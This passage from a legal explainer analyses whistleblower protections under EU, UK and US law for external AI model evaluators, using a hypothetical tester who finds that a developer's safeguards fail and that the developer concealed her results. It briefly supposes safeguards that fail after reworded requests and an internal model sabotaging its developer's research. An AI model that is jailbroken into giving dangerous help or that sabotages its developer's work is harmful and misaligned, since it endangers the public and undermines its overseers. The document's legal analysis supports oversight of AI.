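Ana may not have to wait until May, because the directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur" as well as those that have occurred. If the developer has announced a release date and decided not to repair the safeguards, she could reasonably report that a breach is coming. Her case would be weaker if the developer were still working on the safeguards, because it might fix them in time.

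A model that the developer never releases is much harder to bring within the Act. In their guide to the directive, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether whistleblower protection extends to risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model. The Act's preamble suggests that its duties shouldn't apply to a model used for purely internal processes if these aren't essential for a product or service offered to others and don't affect people's rights. This exemption might cover a developer that uses an internal model only to research the next one, but it might not cover a developer that uses the model to write the code for its public products.

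An evaluator could also point out that providers of models with systemic risk must consider risks that stem from "the development" of a model, as well as its sale and use. This wording helps if the developer made serious mistakes while building a model it sells, but it doesn't clearly help if the developer has never placed the model on the EU market, because the developer may then not be a provider of that model.

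This matters especially for embedded evaluators, who may see models that a developer uses only internally. An evaluator who discovers that an internal model is sabotaging the company's research might have found something more alarming than Ana did, but have no breach of the AI Act to report.

### Dangers that break no rule

The directive's minimum protection covers only reports of breaches, so it doesn't protect Ana if the model is dangerous but lawful. Such cases are rarer in the EU than in the United States because the AI Act requires a provider that knows of a serious systemic risk to mitigate it. If the safeguards fail after a few reworded requests, Ana can reasonably suspect that the developer hasn't done enough. The directive also treats conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules as a breach, even if the conduct complies with their wording.

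A danger could still be lawful for several reasons. The model might be too small to count as having systemic risk. The risk might be serious for a few people but not widespread enough. Or the developer might have taken every precaution the law requires and still have a product Ana considers too dangerous to sell. Experts could easily disagree about the last case, and an evaluator who merely disagrees with a regulator's standard isn't reporting a breach.

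The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, goes further because it doesn't require workers to identify a breach of law. Its chapter on safety and security describes how companies can encourage a healthy attitude to risk. They should remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks.

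But the code gives these steps as examples of a healthy risk culture, not as rights workers can enforce. It refers to workers who got their information through work "for" the company that signed the code. A self-employed tester could argue that this includes them. This is harder for Ana to argue, since her nonprofit isn't paid and values its independence from the developer.

Under the code's main commitment to outsiders, companies that sign it agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to models after release. They also agree not to take legal or technical measures against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing the findings. Among other conditions, evaluators must respect user data, avoid serious risks to public safety and follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

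"Technical" retaliation would include blocking an evaluator's account, so the code directly addresses withdrawn access, which the directive never mentions. If Ana repeated her tests on the public model under these terms, the developer should not withdraw her access for publishing the results. The promise doesn't cover the pre-release tests that the developer concealed.

Companies that sign must also send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model with systemic risk. They should include with it any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. A developer that left out Ana's report would have to explain why. Its own confidentiality agreement would be a weak reason, because the developer could waive it at any time.

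OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined. Signing is voluntary, but companies use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another adequate way. Breaking a promise could therefore weaken a company's position with the Commission, but it would not give Ana or her nonprofit a claim for damages.

### National laws

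Ana normally can't sue a private company under a directive alone. She needs a national law that implements it, although national courts must interpret their laws in line with the directive as far as they can. She could also argue that Article 87 binds everyone directly because the AI Act is a regulation. It's hard to predict whether a court would agree, since the rules Article 87 refers to are instructions to member states.

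Germany has removed the problem for Ana. Its whistleblower act protects reports on a list of subjects, and the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) added breaches of the AI Act as a separate item. The amendment took effect on 29 July 2026, four days before the EU's own deadline. It covers "provisions" of the AI Act in general, so it includes the duties of general-purpose model providers.

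France didn't need to extend a list, because its general whistleblower law has covered breaches of EU law on any subject since 2022. The law also covers threats to the public interest, even if nobody has broken a rule. If Ana worked in Paris, the law could therefore protect her in the lawful-danger version too, provided she acted in good faith and received no direct payment for reporting. French law also protects nonprofit organisations that help a whistleblower, which could give her employer a second basis for protection.

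Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 is similarly broad. It covers failures to comply with a legal obligation and dangers to the health or safety of any individual, wherever in the world they occur. But it excludes matters that it is the function of the worker or the worker's employer to detect, unless the employer itself did something wrong. A developer might argue that finding dangers is what an evaluation organisation does. Ana could answer that her nonprofit tests models and has no role in monitoring what companies tell the public or the Commission. The directive has no such exception, so an Irish court should be reluctant to apply the Act's exception to a breach of the AI Act.

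An evaluator has a fairly good chance of being covered in these three states, but may not in others. Koivula and Koch reported that all member states had passed whistleblower laws by July 2025. However, they noted that the Commission had found shortcomings in several, including in the subjects the laws cover and their protection against retaliation. They also warned that states might be slow to add the AI Act to those laws. When they wrote their guide, before August 2026, Ireland had not yet named an official recipient for disclosures about AI, although its Protected Disclosures Commissioner could take them.

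### Reporting to the AI Office

The AI Office opened its own reporting channel on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is for individuals "professionally connected" to a provider of general-purpose models or to certain other AI companies. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors among its intended users. Ana tested the developer's model under an agreement between the two organisations, so she should qualify. She can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous, even while answering officials' questions through a secure inbox.

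Pingen reports that the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and decides within 14 whether it is the right authority. The Office gives feedback on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI found that only three dedicated staff members receive the reports, and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which had advised the Commission on the tool, praised it but noted that outsiders could not verify how well the protections worked in practice.

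A report to the AI Office should carry the same protection as one to a national authority, because Article 6(4) of the directive protects people who report to EU bodies "under the same conditions". Koivula and Koch nevertheless expected the strongest protection to come from reporting through national authorities, which can pass cases on, but they wrote before member states had updated their laws to cover the AI Act. For an evaluator in Germany, where the law now lists the Act, the AI Office looks like the better choice for a report about a general-purpose model, since it has the expertise and the power to act. An evaluator in a state where the law's coverage of the Act is unclear could ask a lawyer whether to report to both.

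With so few testers, the developer might still guess that Ana made the report. She would keep her rights, because the directive protects people who report anonymously and are later identified. But it could be hard to prove that the developer had guessed and had acted for that reason.

The nonprofit has no equivalent channel for these breaches. Organisations can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but they must identify themselves, and the tool excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties that Ana's developer probably broke. A third channel accepts complaints about those articles from "downstream providers", companies that build another provider's general-purpose model into their own AI systems, but an organisation that only tests models isn't one. The nonprofit could still write an ordinary letter to the Commission, but it would be better protected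 if Ana made the report.

### Evaluators outside the EU

Many external evaluators work outside the EU. A METR employee in Berkeley who discovered a breach of the AI Act could report it through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. But AIWI warns that the EU's protection against retaliation doesn't cover people working in the United States, so the employee would be relying on the AI Office to keep their identity secret.

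Californian law wouldn't automatically fill the gap, because section 1102.5 concerns breaches of federal, state and local rules, and a breach of the AI Act alone isn't enough. Ana would be much safer in California if she reported the false public statement to the state's Attorney General as a breach of SB 53. She could also tell the AI Office, but she couldn't assume that an American court would protect that report just because it protected the first.

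The position is less clear for someone who lives in the EU but has an American contract. Koivula and Koch believe the directive covers people based in the EU under a non-EU contract, as well as people based elsewhere under an EU employment contract. AIWI describes the protection as limited to people whose contracts come under EU law. Koivula and Koch's view is more convincing for employees who work in the EU, because under the EU's choice-of-law rules an employer can't use a foreign-law clause to deprive an employee of the mandatory protections of the country where they normally work.

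A self-employed tester doesn't benefit from that rule. If Ana contracts directly with the developer under California law, a German judge might or might not consider the whistleblower rules important enough to override the contract. The outcome would also depend on where the lawsuit takes place. Contracts often name a court as well as a law, and a judge in San Francisco would have no duty to apply the directive's immunity. Ana could ask that judge to refuse enforcement on public policy grounds, but the result would be as uncertain as it is for American evaluators.

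The nonprofit in Berlin has a similar weakness. German law protects Ana's job because she and her employer are both in Germany. It gives the nonprofit less protection against a lawsuit in California under an agreement that specifies Californian law and courts. Before signing, the nonprofit could ask for EU law and an EU court, or for a clause stating that the agreement does not restrict any report the directive protects.

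## British evaluators and the staff of government testing institutes

Britain left the European Union before the deadline for implementing the whistleblower directive, so evaluators there rely on the older *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which added whistleblower rules (Part IVA) to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Unlike the directive, these rules protect warnings about a danger even if nobody has broken a law. But they mostly govern what an employer may do to its own workers, and a developer is rarely an evaluator's employer.

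Suppose now that Ana and her nonprofit are in London.

### What Ana may report

Section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* covers criminal offences, failures to comply with a legal obligation, and danger to anyone's health or safety, among other things. Ana must reasonably believe that her information tends to show one of these and that reporting it is in the public interest. The danger or breach can be anywhere in the world. The list also includes deliberate concealment of anything else on it, so Ana could report both the dangerous model and the developer's attempt to hide her results. If the model were dangerous but the developer had broken no law, she could still report the model.

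The wrongdoer doesn't have to be the whistleblower's employer. In *Hibbins v Hesters Way Neighbourhood Project* (2008), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the law could protect a teacher who gave the police information about a rape suspect, even though the suspect had no role in running her workplace.

An evaluator may have more trouble with the word "likely". Section 43B covers danger that has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, and in *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about legal obligations, the same tribunal read "likely" to mean more probable than not. Ana's employer could argue that a biological attack using the model is improbable. Ana could answer that she only has to believe that people are likely to be put in danger, not that they are likely to be hurt, and that selling a model with such weak safeguards already endangers them. An evaluator who has found only early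 signs that a model might sabotage its developer's research would have a weaker answer.

### Protection that stops at the nonprofit's door

The nonprofit cannot lawfully dismiss Ana mainly because of a protected report, or harm her in other ways for making one. She needs no minimum length of service to claim, and the law doesn't cap her compensation for dismissal. The nonprofit might say that it dismissed her to keep its access to models. A tribunal would have to decide the real reason, and Ana could point out that only her report had put that access at risk.

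Her employment contract can't stop her from reporting either, because section 43J, in *Part IVA Protected disclosures*, voids any term that "purports to preclude the worker from making a protected disclosure". An employer that sues a worker over such a report may be retaliating unlawfully, according to *Suing whistleblowers for a breach of confidence is not a viable strategy*, a law firm's note on a recent case.

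But section 43J applies only to agreements "between a worker and his employer", so the nonprofit's contract with the developer stays in force. If that contract makes the nonprofit responsible for what its staff disclose, the developer can sue the nonprofit over Ana's report, even though the nonprofit had no legal power to prevent it. The developer can also refuse to share its next model, and neither Ana nor the nonprofit can claim under Part IVA, because the developer employs neither of them. A British evaluation organisation therefore has good reason to ask for a reporting exception at least as wide as its employees' statutory rights.

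The developer could also sue Ana herself. She signed no agreement with the developer, but English law imposes a duty of confidence on someone who receives information knowing it is confidential. Part IVA gives her no immunity from a suit by a company that doesn't employ her, so she would have to rely on the public interest defence that judges have developed.

*Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984) is an encouraging precedent. Two former employees of a manufacturer gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of breath-testing machines the police were using to prosecute drivers. The Court of Appeal allowed the newspaper to publish, and held that the defence doesn't require misconduct by the company. This fits the lawful-danger version better than the American public policy cases do, because those depended on concealed wrongdoing. However, the judges also recognised that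 a confidential report to the police or another responsible body may sometimes serve the public better than a newspaper story. As in the United States, Ana could not be sure of winning before she reported.

### Choosing a recipient

Ana has the fewest conditions to meet if she tells her own employer or a lawyer. She can also tell another organisation if she believes the problem is mainly its responsibility, so a warning to the developer can count as a protected disclosure, for which the nonprofit could not lawfully punish her.

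Ana can also report to a "prescribed person", a public body or official on a government list. Each covers particular subjects, and she must reasonably believe that her report falls within them and is substantially true. The Health and Safety Executive covers danger to the public from work activities, while the Competition and Markets Authority covers commercial conduct that harms consumers. A member of Parliament can receive reports on any subject on the list. None of these was set up to supervise AI models. The competition authority looks suitable for a report about a false statement to customers, but it's less clear where Ana should send a warning about biological weapons.

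The UK AI Security Institute would probably understand Ana's results best. Because it is a research body rather than a regulator, she would probably have to meet the stricter tests that also apply to disclosures to the press. Under section 43G, she must not act for personal gain and must have a good reason for going to the institute, for example because she has already told her employer or reasonably fears retaliation. The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances.

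In judging that, a tribunal must consider whether Ana's disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality that her employer owes to someone else. Nearly every external evaluator's employer owes such a duty to the developer. The developer's agreement can therefore weaken Ana's protection even though the matching term in her own contract is void. The test doesn't apply to a report to a prescribed person, which is a strong reason to report to one.

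Section 43H sets fewer conditions for disclosures about an "exceptionally serious" failure. Ana would not have to try her employer first, though she would still have to act reasonably. A publicly sold model that gives expert help with biological weapons could well qualify. The 1998 version also required good faith. Parliament removed that condition in 2013, and a tribunal may now reduce compensation by up to a quarter if the whistleblower acted in bad faith.

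### When the developer counts as the employer

A self-employed tester may have better protection against the developer than a nonprofit's employee does. Section 43K extends the meaning of "worker" in Part IVA to people who contract to do work for someone's business at a place the business doesn't control. This includes a biologist who tests a model from home for a fee, and hiring an assistant doesn't disqualify her, though it might in New York. The developer counts as her employer. It can't lawfully cancel her contract because she made a protected report, and any term in her confidentiality agreement that forbids such a report is void. She loses this protection if the developer is a client of a business she runs, so a consultant who sells testing to several companies may not be covered. An unpaid specialist may also struggle to show that she had a contract to do work.

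Section 43K also covers workers whom one organisation supplies to another. In *McTigue v University Hospital Bristol NHS Foundation Trust* (2016), an agency employed a nurse and supplied her to a hospital trust. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the trust was her employer under whistleblower law if it and the agency had both substantially determined the terms of her engagement.

Evaluators who work inside a developer's British office could use this decision. They would have to show that they worked for the developer, rather than merely in its office, and that it largely set their terms, such as their hours, equipment and secrecy rules. If they succeeded, any secrecy terms they had signed with the developer could not stop them from making a protected report, although the developer's agreement with their organisation would remain in force. An evaluator who tests a model remotely, as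 Ana does, would find this argument much harder to make.

The latest reforms, in the *Employment Rights Act 2025*, became law on 18 December 2025 but don't change any of this. Under the Act, workers' reports of sexual harassment have expressly counted as protected disclosures since April 2026. The Act will also void agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination. According to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*, that rule will start in 2027 and won't apply to existing agreements. Neither change concerns AI or contracts between organisations.

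### Officials at the UK AI Security Institute

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and most of its staff are civil servants. If Ana worked there, the government would already have her results. She would need protection mainly if her superiors decided to say nothing despite knowing that the developer had misreported the tests.

The Civil Service Code forbids officials from disclosing official information without authority, even after they leave. An official who is asked to break the Code can complain within the department and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. The Commission could consider, for example, a complaint that managers had told Ana to mislead ministers, but it could not investigate a company for misleading the public.

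Part IVA also covers civil servants, except those who work for the intelligence agencies. If Ana made a protected report to a prescribed person, the department could not lawfully discipline her for breaking the Code. But a disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime, and officials are subject to secrecy offences that usually don't apply to private evaluators.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials to make damaging, unauthorised disclosures about security and intelligence, defence or international relations. These categories do not include a developer's ordinary business secrets, but section 4 of the Act also covers information whose disclosure is likely to result in an offence. If Ana published the wording that got past the safeguards, prosecutors could argue that she had made a biological attack more likely. They would have much more trouble using section 4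 against a statement that the developer had concealed a failed test, provided it contained no hazardous detail. If Ana were prosecuted under that section, she could not rely on a public interest defence, because the House of Lords held in *R v Shayler* (2002) that the Act does not provide one.

### Officials at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees, but not those in posts the government classes as policy-making. It forbids retaliation against an employee who discloses what they reasonably believe is a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee may disclose this to anyone, including a newspaper, unless the information is classified or its disclosure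 is "specifically prohibited by law".

The Supreme Court interpreted that exclusion in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off certain overnight flights. His agency dismissed him for breaking its secrecy regulations. The court held that a disclosure is specifically prohibited by law only if a statute prohibits it, so the regulations did not remove his protection. Likewise, neither the centre's own secrecy rules nor its promises to a developer would be enough to remove Ana's protection.

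The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose businesses' trade secrets and certain other confidential information they learn through their work, unless the law authorises it. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. The Act covers information from an agency's own examinations, so a developer could argue that it includes an evaluator's test results as well as the documents the company supplied. If a government testing centre tests the model under a cooperative research and development agreement, a common form of contract between federal laboratories and companies, another statute forbids the centre to disclose the company's confidential commercial information.

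Ana could reply that a failed safeguard isn't a trade secret, or that the Whistleblower Protection Act itself authorises her disclosure. Both arguments are reasonable, but she would risk a criminal conviction by relying on them. An official who wants to warn the public or even California's Attorney General may therefore be in a worse position than a private evaluator.

Ana would be much safer going to the inspector general of the Department of Commerce, an internal watchdog with access to the department's records. The exclusion for disclosures prohibited by law doesn't apply to reports to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers. The same protection covers unclassified reports to members and committees of Congress. An inspector general may not reveal Ana's identity without her consent unless disclosure becomes unavoidable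 during the investigation.

One serious gap is that the Act may not protect disclosures of purely private wrongdoing. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it does not in *Aviles v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2015), where a tax official had accused an oil company of tax fraud. Other courts might disagree, and a danger to public health isn't quite the same as a private breach of law. Still, Ana would be safer reporting the government's conduct as well as the developer's. For example, she could report that her managers knew about the false statement and left the public in danger. The inspector general would also be better able to act on such a report, because he or she can investigate the centre's handling of her results but has no general power over AI companies.

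The rules on officials' secrecy agreements may change too. In September 2026, Virginia Democrats proposed letting federal whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplined them for violating a nondisclosure agreement. The Trump administration was considering drastically expanding such agreements at the time, according to *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026).

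### Private evaluators whom the government pays

A private evaluator may qualify for federal protection if their employer receives public money. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees, as well as people who work for the government under personal services contracts. According to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information* (2016), they may report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", the misuse of federal money, or a breach of law related to a federal contract or grant.

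If Ana's nonprofit had a grant from the centre to test AI models, it could not lawfully dismiss her for warning an inspector general about the developer's model, even if the danger she reported was lawful. The wording ties breaches of law, but not dangers, to a federal contract or grant, so she could argue that she is protected whichever project the grant paid for. A court might still expect some connection to the grant. It would be harder to claim protection for reporting only the developer's false statement, because breaking California's AI law isn't necessarily related to any federal contract.

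Most evaluators won't qualify. METR relies on donations, and free access to a developer's models is not a federal grant. A developer's own government contract wouldn't make the nonprofit a subcontractor unless the testing was part of the work the developer had agreed to do for the government.

Ana would also have to report to the right recipient. Besides inspectors general, section 4712 covers reports to members of Congress, the Government Accountability Office, the officials who manage the contract, law enforcement agencies, courts, and managers at her own organisation responsible for handling misconduct, but not reports to the press. If the nonprofit retaliated, the agency that funded it could order it to reinstate her and pay damages, and she could go to federal court if the agency refused. The developer could still end the nonprofit's access, and section 4712 doesn't give anyone immunity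 from a suit over confidentiality.

### The contractor bill of 2026

On 21 May 2026 the Senate passed S. 4631, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act. The text on congress.wiki (2026) replaces "employee" with "protected individual", which includes contractors, subcontractors and grantees themselves. The bill would therefore protect a self-employed tester with a federal contract. It would also protect an evaluation organisation with a federal grant, whereas none of the American laws discussed so far clearly protects organisations.

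The bill would also protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to their contract. Currently, a reprisal can be lawful if an executive branch official has the authority to order it and leaves the contractor no choice. The bill would end this exception by stating that no executive branch official has the authority to request a reprisal.

The protection would do less about reprisals by developers. An agency can order a contractor or grantee to undo a reprisal, but a developer whose models a federally funded nonprofit tests may be neither. Even if the developer has a federal contract, the nonprofit would have to persuade the agency that withdrawing voluntary access was discrimination that the law forbids. The protection would work best where the developer had hired the nonprofit as a subcontractor on a government project, because cancelling that subcontract would be a much clearer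 reprisal.

The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. During the debate, Representative Eric Burlison cited a finding by the housing department's inspector general that weak protection had discouraged contractors from coming forward, according to the *Congressional Record* (2026). The Senate's version would repeal section 4712's exception for the intelligence agencies, while the House's would keep it, a difference that will matter to a private evaluator who tests models for the National Security Agency. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* noted that Congress had to settle the differences between the versions before sending a bill to the president.

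The House took up the Senate's bill on 30 November. The presiding officer declared it passed on a voice vote, but Representative Glenn Grothman, who had moved the bill, objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the decision, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) listed the recorded vote for 1 December and described the bill "as amended". Even if the House approves it, the Senate must accept the amendments before the bill can go to the president, so evaluators should rely on the existing section 4712 for now.

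## Trade-secret immunity: the consultant who reported FirstEnergy

American whistleblower laws mostly limit what an employer may do to its own staff, so a developer that doesn't employ Ana can still sue her. She never signed the developer's confidentiality agreement, so its most obvious claim would be under trade-secret law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let companies bring trade-secret suits under federal law, but it also protects individuals who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. In 2021 this immunity defeated trade-secret claims by FirstEnergy, a power company, against an outside consultant who had reported it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

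### The conditions for immunity

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, under *Exceptions to prohibitions*, gives any "individual" immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law. The individual need not work for the owner of the secret, so an unpaid specialist on an expert panel qualifies just as Ana does.

The individual may give the secret to an attorney, or to a federal, state or local official "either directly or indirectly", so a lawyer can pass it on. Before 2016, federal law exempted a report only if the agency had lawful authority over the suspected violation. *Immunity from Liability for Confidential Disclosure of a Trade Secret* (U.S. Congress, 2016) removed that requirement, which helps evaluators because it's often unclear which agency supervises AI. Ana could even write to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models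 but doesn't enforce laws. But the list of permitted recipients includes no foreign officials, so if she sent her results to the EU's AI Office, an American court could find that the immunity didn't apply.

A disclosure to an official must be "in confidence", which can be hard to establish later. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), the court refused at an early stage to dismiss a trade-secret claim against an employee who had used company documents in complaints to a state agency, partly because it couldn't tell whether she had complained in confidence. A person may also put a secret in a court filing, provided the court keeps the filing sealed.

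The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The section doesn't limit which laws count, so a breach of California's SB 53 should be enough. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), a discrimination case, a former employee had given company documents to her lawyer. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018), the judge appeared to be the first to dismiss a trade-secret claim because of the immunity.

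Any contract with an employee that governs confidential information must mention the immunity or refer to a policy that explains it. The rule expressly defines "employee" to include contractors and consultants. An employer that gives no notice can't recover legal fees or extra damages for wilful misappropriation when it sues that person, but the person has the immunity even without notice. A developer that hires Ana directly must give her this notice. If she works for the nonprofit, the nonprofit must give it to her, and the developer's contract with the nonprofit need not mention the immunity.

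### What happened to Michael Pircio

Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a Cleveland consulting firm that helped FirstEnergy comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate accounting and internal controls. He started in March 2020 and tested FirstEnergy's computer controls. His position was much like Ana's. FirstEnergy had forbidden Clearsulting's employees to copy its confidential information without approval, and Pircio had promised secrecy in his employment agreement.

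That summer, prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a corruption case that implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded FirstEnergy files from a workspace the company shared with Clearsulting and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. Clearsulting dismissed him on 30 July. The companies alleged that he took 57 files after his dismissal, some of them unrelated to his work. Clearsulting also argued that it had dismissed him for downloading files, which is hard to reconcile with the allegation that he took them afterward. In August, Clearsulting told him to delete the files, and his lawyer replied that only counsel and, through counsel, the government had received them.

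FirstEnergy and Clearsulting sued Pircio together. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio had to decide whether the case could continue, assuming the companies' allegations were true.

| Claim | Who brought it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Clearsulting | Failed as far as it concerned protected reporting; the rest could go to a state court |
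| Breach of the federal computer-hacking statute | Both | Failed, because Pircio had not hacked anything |
| Damages under Ohio law for criminal acts | Both | Failed as far as it relied on federal law; the part about an Ohio computer crime could go to a state court |
| Misuse of trade secrets, federal law | FirstEnergy | Failed because of the immunity |
| Misuse of trade secrets, Ohio law | FirstEnergy | Failed because of the immunity |
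| A declaration that Pircio could not use the immunity | Both | The companies did not oppose its dismissal |

The companies argued that Pircio might not have acted "solely" to report wrongdoing. Judge J. Philip Calabrese called this speculation. Even if Pircio's motives were mixed, the companies had not alleged that he showed the files to anyone outside the permitted group. An evaluator who is angry with a developer can therefore still qualify for immunity, at least under this judge's reading.

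The companies' better argument was that the immunity covers only "disclosure", and that Pircio had also acquired the secrets improperly by opening files he had no permission to use. The judge replied that the Act's definition of "improper means" lists theft, bribery and espionage, among other things, but not exceeding one's permission. He added that it would make little sense to protect a whistleblower for handing over a document but not for obtaining it.

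Section 1833(b) doesn't excuse hacking, because it gives no protection for otherwise illegal acts such as "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". Pircio defeated the hacking claim on separate grounds, because the federal appeals court for Ohio doesn't apply the hacking statute to people who misuse access they already have. The Supreme Court adopted a similar reading three months later in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

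Pircio was also lucky that the companies had attached his lawyer's letter to their complaint. Immunity is a defence, and judges rarely accept a defence before both sides have exchanged evidence. But the letter closely followed the wording of section 1833(b), so the companies' own documents proved his defence. A developer that has read the ruling would probably leave such a letter out.

He won, but he still suffered consequences for reporting. He had lost his job, and by then he had agreed to an injunction in the case. According to the law firm Correia & Puth, he also complained that the lawsuit had revealed him as an SEC whistleblower. The judge didn't decide his retaliation claims against Clearsulting. Those claims rested on Ohio law and could go to a state court, along with what remained of the companies' case. He had dropped his claims against FirstEnergy.

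The lawsuit didn't help FirstEnergy much either. *SEC Whistleblower Files Retaliation Lawsuit Against FirstEnergy Corp* (Whistleblower Network News, 2020) reported that the consultant's disclosure had led to an SEC investigation. In May 2021, a federal judge voiced concern that FirstEnergy might have obstructed justice by suing him (Weiss, 2021, *Ohio Judge Has "Grave Concern" FirstEnergy Obstructed Bribery Investigation*). In 2024, the company agreed to pay $100 million to settle with the SEC, according to Energy Central.

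### The insurance director who had to return his documents

Timothy Loftus was a director at the insurer Unum. In September 2016, the company's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how it handled claims. Over the following days, security cameras recorded him leaving the office with boxes and shopping bags of documents. He gave the documents to his lawyer and refused to return them.

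In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts let Unum's trade-secret claims proceed without holding that Loftus lacked immunity. The judge found that he couldn't yet tell which documents Loftus had taken, whether Loftus's lawyer had received all of them, or whether Loftus planned to use them for anything else. Loftus also hadn't filed a whistleblower case that might have explained why he needed them.

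The judge then ordered Loftus to deliver the documents to the court by the next day, destroy all copies and give nothing to any third party without permission. The order was based on conversion, the civil wrong of keeping someone else's property, and section 1833(b) gives no immunity from that. A developer that heard of a planned report could seek a similar order before the evaluator had sent anything. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) advises companies to go to court first.

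*Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), by the Berkeley law professor Peter Menell, criticises the ruling. It argues that Congress meant to spare whistleblowers the lawsuit itself, not just liability. In his view, once a whistleblower swears that only a lawyer or an official has received the documents, the company should have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary. That would make the immunity far more useful to an evaluator with little money, but even the judge who ruled for Pircio treated the immunity as a defence.

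The results may differ more because of procedure than because of any disagreement about the law. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggests that Loftus might have done better by first filing an answer with his own account of the facts. Instead, he asked the judge to dismiss the case based only on Unum's account, which left out the facts that would have protected him.

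Taking more documents than a whistleblower case needs can also expose a person to a trade-secret claim. An Argos employee named Young gave company documents to his lawyer, who filed a whistleblower case for him. Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update Court Addresses Immunity Defense* explains that the judge still let Argos's trade-secret claim continue, because Argos alleged that much of the information had nothing to do with the whistleblower case.

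### Claims that survive the immunity

Section 1833(b) gives immunity only from trade-secret law. Companies can still sue for breach of contract, conversion or breach of a duty of loyalty, as the employers' law firm Ogletree Deakins points out, though they may struggle to prove that the disclosure cost them money. The developer has no contract with Ana, but it could claim that she wrongfully interfered with its contract with the nonprofit. She and the nonprofit might answer such claims with the public-policy defence.

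Pircio's contract also incorporated the immunity, so the Northern District of Ohio held that Clearsulting couldn't use the contract to punish a disclosure that section 1833(b) protects. Other courts don't have to follow that decision. If they do, a developer that includes the required notice in a self-employed tester's contract may lose its contract claim over a protected report, while one that illegally omits the notice loses only the fees and extra damages it could have won in a trade-secret case.

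The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to the press or the public. Joshua Callington inspected factories and other suppliers for UL, a company that audits working conditions for its customers. He told the *New York Times* that such audits had missed migrant child labour, and gave it an unknown number of UL's documents. UL found that he had copied more than 76,000 documents, dismissed him and sued him over trade secrets and breach of contract, among other claims.

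In August 2025 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the suit. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) reports that she accepted that the subject was of public interest, but held that laws protecting reports to the government don't excuse someone who breaks a confidentiality agreement by going to a newspaper. Callington was a kind of outside evaluator, and the public had good reason to want his findings, but neither fact protected him.

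An evaluation organisation probably isn't an "individual" either. In the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, the sections just before the immunity set separate fines for an "organization" that steals trade secrets, so Congress used a different word when it meant organisations. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), a case about torture, the Supreme Court held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being.

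The nonprofit is in a stronger position if Ana makes the report herself. Under section 1833(a), the federal trade-secret chapter creates no right to sue over a disclosure made "in accordance with subsection (b)". That wording isn't limited to suits against the person who made the disclosure, so the nonprofit could rely on it if the developer sued it over Ana's report. Section 1833(a) wouldn't help against a claim under state trade-secret law or for breach of contract.

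The immunity does not cover retaliation. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation may show trade secrets to their lawyer and use them in sealed court papers, but the right to sue has to come from another law. Ana would need a statute such as California's section 1102.5 to sue the nonprofit if it dismissed her. Section 1833(b) also gives nobody a claim against the developer if it withdraws its models.

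### What Ana should hand over

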